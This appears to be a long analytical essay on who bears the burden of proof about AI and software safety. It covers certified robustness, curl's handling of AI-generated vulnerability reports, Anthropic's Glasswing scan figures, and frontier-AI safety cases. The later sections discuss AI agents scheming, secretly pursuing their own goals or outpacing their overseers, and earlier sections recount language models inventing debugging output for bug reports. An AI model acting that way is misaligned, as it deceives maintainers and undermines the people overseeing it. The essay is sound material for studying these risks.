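Some defenders prove their claim instead of waiting for somebody to refute it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this with a method that works on any image classifier. They make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each, classify them all and choose the most common label.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

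$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is now the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64.$$

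The proof works because altering a picture by $d$ moves all its noisy copies by $d$ as well. With two possible labels, the worst classifier consistent with the figures would then give the original label with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

A change of 0.3 reduces this from 90 to 75 per cent at worst, so the label still wins. At 0.64 it can fall to 50 per cent, and beyond that the other label could win. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the same information.

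The certificate still depends partly on sampling, because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network and the defender has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. This leaves a small chance of error, which more copies can reduce. Because the defender draws the noise, the samples are independent, unlike the prompts in many red-team tests.

A radius of 0.64 would let an adversary change one colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or a thousand values by about five levels each. If the adversary spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, each value could change by less than half a level. A slight rotation would usually exceed the limit, even though it would not confuse a person.

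Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that even within that limit, the certificate guarantees only a stable answer, which may be wrong. If the program mistakes a cat for a truck, small changes to the picture won't alter the mistake. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof about one set of pictures does not cover the next picture a user submits.

The software that issues certificates can also have errors. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one such program, which certified an image classifier on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. The auditors found adversarial examples within the certified size for more than the remaining 1.58 per cent.

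Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, worry that users will think a "guarantee" covers more than it does. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for safe use, and that certificates end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. Certificates do end that cycle for the narrow mathematical claim, if the software is correct, but they don't cover an adversary who isn't limited to small changes.

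### Tested and certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers often compare defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. According to Brau and colleagues, the best tested accuracy under attack on it is 74 per cent, up from the 47 per cent that survived re-evaluation in 2018. The developers of the defence that reached 74 per cent trained it on 300 million artificial pictures. They estimate that approaching the method's limit of about 90 per cent would take very roughly a billion times as much computation.

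The best certificates without sampling error come from programs whose design limits how fast their scores can change as the picture changes. The certified results below are from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Kind of evidence | Pictures | Changes covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known attacks | CIFAR-10 | Each colour value by up to 8 levels | 74% |
| Proof | CIFAR-10 | Total size up to 36/255 | 81.7% |
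| Proof | CIFAR-10 | Total size up to 108/255 | 55.8% |
| Proof | ImageNet | Total size up to 36/255 | 41.2% |
| Proof | ImageNet | Total size up to 1 | 22.4% |

The certified 81.7 per cent covers much smaller changes than the tested 74 per cent, so it is not a better result. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture would alter each colour value by about two-thirds of a level, compared with eight levels in the test. But a new attack could lower the tested figure and not the certified one, provided the proof and the software are correct.

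These certificates are of little use to a company with a chatbot. Language models depend on a component called attention, and the usual form of attention has no limit on how sharply its output can change when the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model that anyone has certified against changes as large as those in the table. Even for models that handle images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no defence satisfactorily combines large scale, proof and resistance to realistic attacks.

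### Do harsh standards discourage useful defences?

A defence that an expert can break with full knowledge and unlimited time might still stop most real adversaries, who have neither. *Ares* (2022) reports that practitioners have little enthusiasm for the usual threat model. If reviewers reject every defence that an expert can break, researchers may abandon ideas that would have helped.

Tramèr and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think some versions of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness, but they ask anyone who claims an improvement to support it with a strong test. This is fair, because authors can claim as little as they like. The defence that claimed 16 per cent in 2018 survived, while others that claimed far more did not. The inventor of a defence that stops only weaker attackers can specify such an adversary, explain why users are likely to meet one, and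 test the defence against it. However, most of the thirteen defences did not offer even partial protection in the setting their authors had chosen.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says that the higher bar has greatly reduced the number of poor defences that gain attention. It gives no count, and nobody can count the good ideas that the bar led researchers to drop before publishing. Turner had a similar worry about Christiano's game. The danger of losing good ideas is smaller here because an author whose defence fails the test can still publish a weaker claim, whereas users who rely on a false claim may not learn that it is false until someone attacks them.

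The objection is stronger when it concerns which defence to use. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, users may not want to give up any accuracy on ordinary pictures. When Cohen and colleagues set their method to certify changes of size 3 on ImageNet, it correctly labelled only 44 per cent of unaltered photographs. The undefended ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used got 78 per cent right, so it is the better choice for a low-risk task such as sorting holiday photographs.

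## Reports of software flaws: the cost of false claims

Anyone can check an attack on an image classifier by running it, but checking a report of a security flaw in ordinary software can take an expert hours, even if the sender wrote it in minutes. The formula for the release board's threshold left out this work because it included only the harm from wrong decisions.

The curl project has published unusually detailed figures on that work. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain thirty billion copies of it. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. By May 2025 it had paid $86,000 for 78 confirmed flaws over six years, according to the podcast Open Source Security (2025).

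### The curl bounty

Stenberg told Help Net Security, in *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, that a case began when somebody privately reported a suspected flaw to curl's security team. The team's seven maintainers started work on it immediately. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, lists their tasks: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and write a public advisory. A curl reporter could set off these hours of work with only a suspicion, whereas an intervenor in a reactor hearing needs supporting facts or an expert before the company has to answer. A reporter who turned out to be wrong lost only the chance of a reward.

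This was tolerable while a plausible report took skill to write. Language models then let people produce such reports with almost no effort. One report that curl received in 2025 included debugging output for functions that do not exist, with invented memory addresses.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of July 2025, curl was getting about two reports a week, and about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours. He classed about 20 per cent of the reports as "AI slop", worthless text from a language model.

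Most of the bad reports were therefore not recognisable as slop. If the team could have deleted all the slop unread, the share of genuine reports would have risen only from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

### What one real flaw costs

If a check takes $c$ hours and a fraction $p$ of reports are real, the team spends $c/p$ hours for each real flaw it finds. With three hours and 5 per cent,

$$\frac{3}{0.05}=60 \text{ hours},$$

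of which 57 go on false reports. That counts one person per report. With three or four people, a report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total, so a real flaw costs between 30 and 240.

At 60 hours per real flaw, the team should read reports only if finding one is worth more than 60 hours of other work. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer is plainly worth that much. A minor flaw may not be, and curl published only two flaws that it rated high in severity between 2021 and September 2026. The team can't tell how serious a reported flaw is until somebody has checked it.

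### More reports, and better ones

curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. By then some AI-assisted reports were already good. In December 2025, Stenberg's weekly email *Daniel's week* (2025) recorded that all three flaws then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by April, although reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. A summary of that post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), puts the share of reports that were confirmed at 15 to 16 per cent. When somebody asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the rewards could explain why people stopped sending slop, but not why the rate of reports roughly doubled.

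As reports improved, curl's team needed less time to find each real flaw but had more work overall. If each report takes three hours to check and 15 per cent describe real flaws, the team spends 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw, down from 60. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, so checking them would take over 21 hours a week, compared with six hours a year earlier. The team also had about ten times as many real flaws to fix.

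The curl maintainers coped by refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. In late October they began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, accepts that this gives criminals longer to exploit those flaws. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws that year, more than the bounty had paid for in its first six years.

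### Asking for a demonstration

A project can refuse to investigate unless the reporter supplies a proof of concept, meaning a program or a set of steps that triggers the flaw. Suppose that five of 100 reports are real and four of those five come with a working demonstration. Five of the 95 false reports come with one that seems to work at first. The team spends ten minutes trying each report's demonstration, then three hours on each of the nine that pass. Each real flaw it finds now costs

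$$\frac{100\times\frac{1}{6}+9\times 3}{4}\approx 11 \text{ hours}.$$

In this example, a working demonstration has a likelihood ratio of about 15, which raises the chance that a report is real from 5 to 44 per cent. The team saves about 256 of its 300 hours but misses one in five real flaws.

The lost flaws will tend to be hard to trigger, and some of those are serious. On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. A malicious server could exploit this flaw to run its own code on a computer uploading to it. The attack needed an upload of about 135 kilobytes and an arrangement of memory that varies from system to system, and Stenberg thinks a failed attack would usually just crash the program. Tong supplied a complete packaged environment that reproduced the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. Someone who noticed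 the same mistake by reading the code but couldn't build the attack would have failed a strict demonstration rule. AI tools can also examine code for systems on which curl's maintainers cannot run their usual analysers, and flaws there are harder to demonstrate for the same reason.

A demonstration can also be fake. In one week of September 2025, the curl project twice received "reproducible code" that did not use curl, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 19 September (2025). So the maintainers have to run, or at least read, the code they receive.

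By late 2026 real demonstrations had also become easy to produce. Stenberg says producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". On 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl reports of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with programs to reproduce them. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

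So requiring a demonstration filters out reports of invented behaviour, but not reports of real behaviour that endangers nobody. The company in the poison-gas dispute made the same distinction when it accepted the transcript but denied the harm.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

curl's volunteers did the checking themselves. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, the party that finds the flaws pays for much of it. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software. It also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and engaged six outside security firms to reproduce the results and write reports for the projects' maintainers.

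The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the company's public count that Openwall (2026) posted. The November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
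| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2 per cent applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms had checked. Anthropic sends them the more serious ones first, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different. In May the checkers confirmed only 62.4 per cent of their sample as high or critical, although the model had given every candidate in it one of those ratings. Anthropic's own staff did the checking in a few cases.

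Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Thousands of findings that the firms had confirmed had still not been reported, partly because too few people were available to report them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write fixes.

Outside firms found 94 per cent of the results valid, while curl's maintainers accepted 11 per cent of their batch. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will not fix it because it lies outside their threat model. By a similarly generous standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports (91 per cent) identified real problems. The 11 per cent includes only those that curl's maintainers considered dangerous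 enough to call vulnerabilities. Other projects might also accept more, because curl is heavily inspected and its maintainers had recently raised their standard.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the rate of valid findings for another reason. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. It listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. The second figure is weak evidence of false alarms, because an entry also counts as withdrawn if it repeats a known issue or if somebody edits its details (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Duplicates still waste maintainers' time, and by November Anthropic had found so many among its reports that it had to lower its totals.

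Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is stronger. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own work, but in May the outside firms had also lowered many of Claude's ratings.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in May that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals. It now publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody altered the text, but the hash doesn't show whether the finding is true.

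### Who pays for the screening

Each way of reducing false reports moves the work, or the risk of missing a flaw, to somebody else:

| Remedy | Who bears the burden | True reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Reporters | Flaws that are hard to trigger |
| Reputation score | Newcomers | A first report from an unknown expert |
| Deposit, lost if the report is false | Reporters, above all poor ones | Serious flaws the reporter is unsure about |
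| Automated checking | Whoever runs the checker | Flaws whose effects a machine can't recognise |
| Outside review before reporting | Whoever searches for flaws | Flaws that wait too long in the queue |

A deposit that reporters lose if their report is rejected could discourage careless claims when a project pays rewards. curl's bounty paid about $1,100 per confirmed flaw, so someone whose reports were right 5 per cent of the time could expect $55 for each one, for a few minutes' work with a chatbot. A $60 deposit would have turned that into a small loss, while a careful researcher who was right half the time would still have expected to make about $520 a report. But curl no longer pays rewards, and without one even a reporter who is 90 per cent sure would expect to lose money. The project would also profit from every report it rejected.

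Reputation is easier to administer, but Stenberg wrote in 2025 that it "doesn't help". He also banned people who sent slop, but a ban punishes them only after the team has read the bad report.

Automated checking suits flaws that crash a program or corrupt its memory, since a computer can run the demonstration and detect the result. It would have helped curl little in November, when most of the reports described real bugs and the maintainers had to decide whether they mattered. Outside review is fairer to volunteers than the other remedies, but an individual who finds one flaw can't hire a security firm, so it makes most sense to require it of companies that search thousands of projects by machine.

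### When the defender dismisses a real flaw

Reporters have the opposite complaint, that vendors dismiss real flaws as intended behaviour. One such disagreement followed curl's first Mythos scan, in May 2026, which reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as just a bug. It rejected the other three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings.

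The team may well have been right, since a programmer who ignores the instructions for a software library can create a danger that the library's makers warned about. But a warning doesn't protect people who use an application whose programmer never read it. The vendor also writes the documentation, so it can dismiss a flaw by defining the behaviour as intended, much as the inventor of an image defence can choose a harmless adversary.

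Stenberg says that he now aims to decline more claims when the reported problem does not hurt any users or existing applications, and that curl has raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. The flood of marginal reports has thus raised the standard of proof for everyone who reports later, including people who have found real flaws.

Two things limit curl's power to dismiss reports. The CVE programme, which assigns standard reference numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, so someone else can register a real flaw if curl refuses to. Since October, anyone can read curl's assessments of minor flaws and argue that they should be changed. Whether a flaw is labelled a vulnerability also matters less at curl than it might elsewhere, because the maintainers fix ordinary bugs too.

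When a company fixes only what it accepts as a vulnerability, dismissing a report can leave the flaw in place. To dismiss a report, such a company should at least have to show that it had documented the behaviour before the report arrived. The reporter could then name an application that people use and show that the documented behaviour puts them at risk.

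## Safety cases and capability thresholds

curl's maintainers publish their software and wait for somebody to report a flaw. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer often has to write a safety case first, arguing from evidence that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. AI developers have started to write them too.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case. The scope specifies the system, its users and the conditions of use. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments.

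Readers of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise, so the developer carries the burden of persuasion. The developer has to explain why the tests it ran or the standards it followed make the system safe enough, not just list them. This burden continues after release, since a safety case should last from the start of development until the system goes out of use, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

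### A small inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect developers of weaker AI systems to rely mostly on inability arguments, which claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if somebody wanted it to. As systems improve, developers will have to argue instead that controls would stop the system from causing one, or that it would behave well without them.

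Suppose the company in the poison-gas dispute claims that for the next six months its chatbot cannot give an untrained person significant help in making a poisonous gas. Adapted from the steps that Clymer and colleagues describe, its argument might look like this:

| What the company argues | A defeater the reviewer could raise |
|---|---|
| Its experts have found the ways a poisoner might use the chatbot | Users will connect it to other software that the experts did not consider |
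| The test tasks are easier than real poisoning, so a model that fails them cannot help | A poisoner could combine half an answer with a textbook |
| The chatbot fails the tasks even after training on them | The training was too weak to bring out the ability |
| It will still fail them in six months | The company is trying to make it better at chemistry |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, would call these undercutting defeaters. They challenge the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the chatbot is dangerous. The tester's transcript would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim directly. An undercutting defeater is usually much easier to produce, and it may be enough. At Seabrook, the citizens' group won stricter licence conditions by questioning whether the tests represented the plant's concrete.

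The company needs all four steps to be true. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, and the steps are independent, it should be only 66 per cent sure of the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* does this calculation for part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which the developer promises to detect any new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. That part has seven components. To be 95 per cent sure of the promise, the developer must be about 99.3 per cent sure of each one:

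$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993.$$

Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in how quickly a company will notice an attack that nobody has invented yet. A developer who spells out ten assumptions will also get a lower score than one who mentions three and leaves out the rest, so a fixed pass mark would reward developers for leaving things out. A reviewer could still use the numbers to find the weakest step.

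### How Assurance 2.0 treats a defeater

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. When somebody raises a defeater, the developer investigates it. If the investigation refutes it, the developer can dismiss it and record why. If the investigation sustains it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. The developer can also accept what remains as a residual doubt, after assessing the risk and consciously deciding to take it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. Such a case may still contain doubts, but somebody has examined each one.

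Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, up to the claim that the system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that the claim stays unsupported if investigation cannot settle whether the defeater holds. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, even though the reviewer raised the defeater.

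The developer can resolve a tie by accepting the doubt, which is reasonable if it can estimate the risk. In the cyberattack example, however, monitoring might miss a new kind of attack for weeks, and nobody can estimate the damage without knowing what the attack would be. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment here but doesn't provide a method. It therefore matters a great deal who may accept the doubt. Before the *Challenger* accident, Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times in a row, and a developer that accepts its own residual doubts can do the same.

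A large safety case may have dozens of defeaters, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes an order for tackling them. The team begins with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then moves on to those that would force the widest changes. It ranks the rest by a score, which with equal weights is

$$\frac{\text{probability of being sustained}+\text{impact}}{\text{effort}}.$$

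The impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team could dismiss the defeater. The first example of a defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Its hypothetical inputs are a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which give a score of 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Its inputs, also hypothetical, are a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, which give a score of 0.85. The team therefore investigates the undetected attacks first.

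The formula is flawed because it adds probability to impact, which lets the larger probabilities outweigh the impacts. A defeater with a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.5 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.33 and rank below the undetected attacks, although its impact is six times as great. Multiplying probability by impact would reverse the order. The paper notes that the impacts in its example are much smaller than the probabilities, and tells teams to check how the weights affect the ranking. The ranking matters because a team that is short of time may not resolve every defeater before release.

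### A case with 17 open defeaters

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write their software. The safety case is an argument that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which includes any death, over three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance among the possible causes and assign 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues goals of its own.

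They list 18 defeaters. They replaced the claim that one defeater attacked, but the other 17 remain unresolved, including six that they rate as highly severe. Three of the six concern an inability argument that they plan to delete. Another of the six is that the agent might act faster than anyone overseeing it can respond. One of the less severe defeaters is that nobody has explained where the 1 in 10,000 target came from.

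Barrett and colleagues say that these open defeaters should not count as evidence that the case will fail, because each one shows where RobotCorp needs more evidence or a better argument. They are right about a case that is still under construction, but by the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim that the agent is safe has no support yet. They deal with this by changing the manager's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. An unfinished case can justify that spending, but in a case for release, the need for more work would be a poor excuse for leaving defeaters open.

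One open defeater is that working with the agent could change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues don't think more evidence or better arguments can resolve this, so RobotCorp will eventually have to accept the doubt or do without the agent.

### What a reviewer has to show

If any objection could suspend a safety claim, a reviewer could block every release by asking whether the tests had missed something, because no set of tests can rule that out.

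*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for objections, partly to prevent frivolous ones. The reviewer must give a reason for the objection, list its assumptions, say which component and conditions it applies to, and estimate how serious it is. In the paper's example, a developer claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and a reviewer objects that there may be unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. The developer can answer by measuring the wind higher up or by limiting how high the drone may fly.

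A reviewer of the chatbot could object that the company tested it only in English, although it also answers in Spanish, where safety training may work less well. The objection is specific enough for the company to answer. The reviewer doesn't have to show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers in Spanish, because the company is asking for approval and can run the tests far more easily than an outsider can. The reviewer therefore has a burden of production, like an intervenor in a reactor hearing, and the burden of persuasion stays with the company.

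If the company has not said which languages it tested, the reviewer should be able to object to the omission, as intervenors can. Otherwise a company could protect a weak argument by publishing less of it. The reviewer would still have to name the missing information and the claim that depends on it.

Gohar and colleagues derived their form from 46 papers and tried it on two systems. They have not yet tested it with users, so nobody knows whether it would discourage frivolous objections or just make them longer. The curl project's experience suggests that a form alone won't be enough, because people can use language models to fill it in.

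### Looking only for good news

In 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of the British Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured by the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

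Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format encourages this mistake. If a company asks engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is safe and interpret doubtful results in its favour. She would rather have them look for ways it could cause harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this kind of criticism and admit that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

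The usual reply is that someone else should argue the negative case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does no harm because the prosecutor has the opposite bias. The developer's own team would look for defeaters first, then colleagues who did not work on the case, then outsiders. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system found that it might launch a missile by accident. A person involved in that review thought the reviewers found the problem partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

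Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. A risk case is easier to make because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out about such countercases, one strong defeater is enough to prove the point.

The comparison with a trial leaves out two things that make trials work: a prosecutor can obtain evidence that the defence would rather withhold, and neither lawyer decides the verdict. If reviewers see only what the developer publishes, or if the developer decides whether their objections succeed, the two biases won't cancel out.

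### Outside reviews of Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that an AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to do so. Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

Six outsiders spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear case, but doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples to support this, and countered with two accidents in which nobody had hidden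 anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

These accidents still count against DeepMind's case about scheming, because a scheming AI could do deliberately what a careless engineer did by mistake. Even if its developers caught it afterwards, the damage would already be done. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which starts at $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that. One counterexample is enough, though, and the CrowdStrike failure qualifies, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.

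The reviewers also could not tell what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". It might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Nor did they know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Their review therefore identifies gaps in the published argument, some of which DeepMind might be able to fill from its own files.

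Anthropic worked more closely with its reviewers on a pilot report about sabotage, published in October 2025. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic said working with its reviewers led it to revise its account of how such harm might happen. It also changed its training to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

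Because METR made an overall judgment, it could endorse the conclusion while objecting to parts of the argument. Under the strict rule of Assurance 2.0, an unresolved objection to a necessary step would have left the conclusion unsupported. METR's approach is more practical when several arguments support the same conclusion, but it gives the developer less reason to repair the weak ones. In this case, Anthropic made changes even though METR's verdict did not require them.

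### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Many AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Some companies apply these safeguards as soon as they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has. The attacker then doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that it is below the threshold.

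In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to stop people from using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

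OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have worked for those 25 days under weaker controls on a model it later judged critical. OpenAI also paused some of its training that month, but the attack on Hugging Face in July had given it other reasons to do so.

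A low standard of proof makes more sense for safeguards than for withdrawal. By the earlier formula, the threshold for withdrawing the chatbot was 1 per cent if acting on a false claim costs $D$ and ignoring a true one costs $99D$. If safeguards would prevent the same harm at a tenth of the cost, the threshold falls to

$$\frac{0.1D}{0.1D+99D}\approx 0.1\%.$$

Safeguards can still block legitimate uses. Filters sometimes refuse to answer a chemistry student or a security researcher, and restricted access can keep a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. The rule can also discourage testing, because a developer that has already installed the safeguards has little reason to pay for the difficult tests that would show whether it needed them. If the model is harmless, users may then face needless restrictions for years.

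If companies took the rule literally, it would apply to every model, because no finite set of tests can rule out danger completely. In practice, "ruled out" means that somebody considers the remaining probability small enough, and companies rarely say how small. Two developers with identical test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the rule.

A fixed margin would make the rule easier to check. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its dangerous capability levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Outsiders can check whether a test score is below a published threshold, but DeepMind must also justify the gap between that threshold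 and the dangerous level. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their own model, decided what the tests had ruled out, and chose the safeguards. A company in that position has an obvious reason to find a model safe when the safeguards would be expensive. When they are cheap, it may prefer to say that it "cannot rule out" the danger, which sounds responsible and avoids admitting that it has built something dangerous. It would be better for the developer to state before testing which results would rule out the danger, and for somebody outside the company to decide whether the tests produced those results.

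### Safety cases during training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. Researchers had written about them mainly as a way to decide whether to release a model, although Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues both mention that safety cases could also inform training decisions. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

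A safety case for training is harder to write because the developer can't test today what the model will be able to do after another month of training. An inability argument would need a safety margin large enough to cover whatever the model might learn in that time. Barrett and colleagues already doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems, and cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Without an inability argument, the developer would have to argue that its controls are strong enough or that the model's goals are harmless. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that relies on harmless goals to show that a model is safe in every setting. The safety case based on debate was partly an attempt to justify trust in a model, but it still depends on claims that nobody has established.

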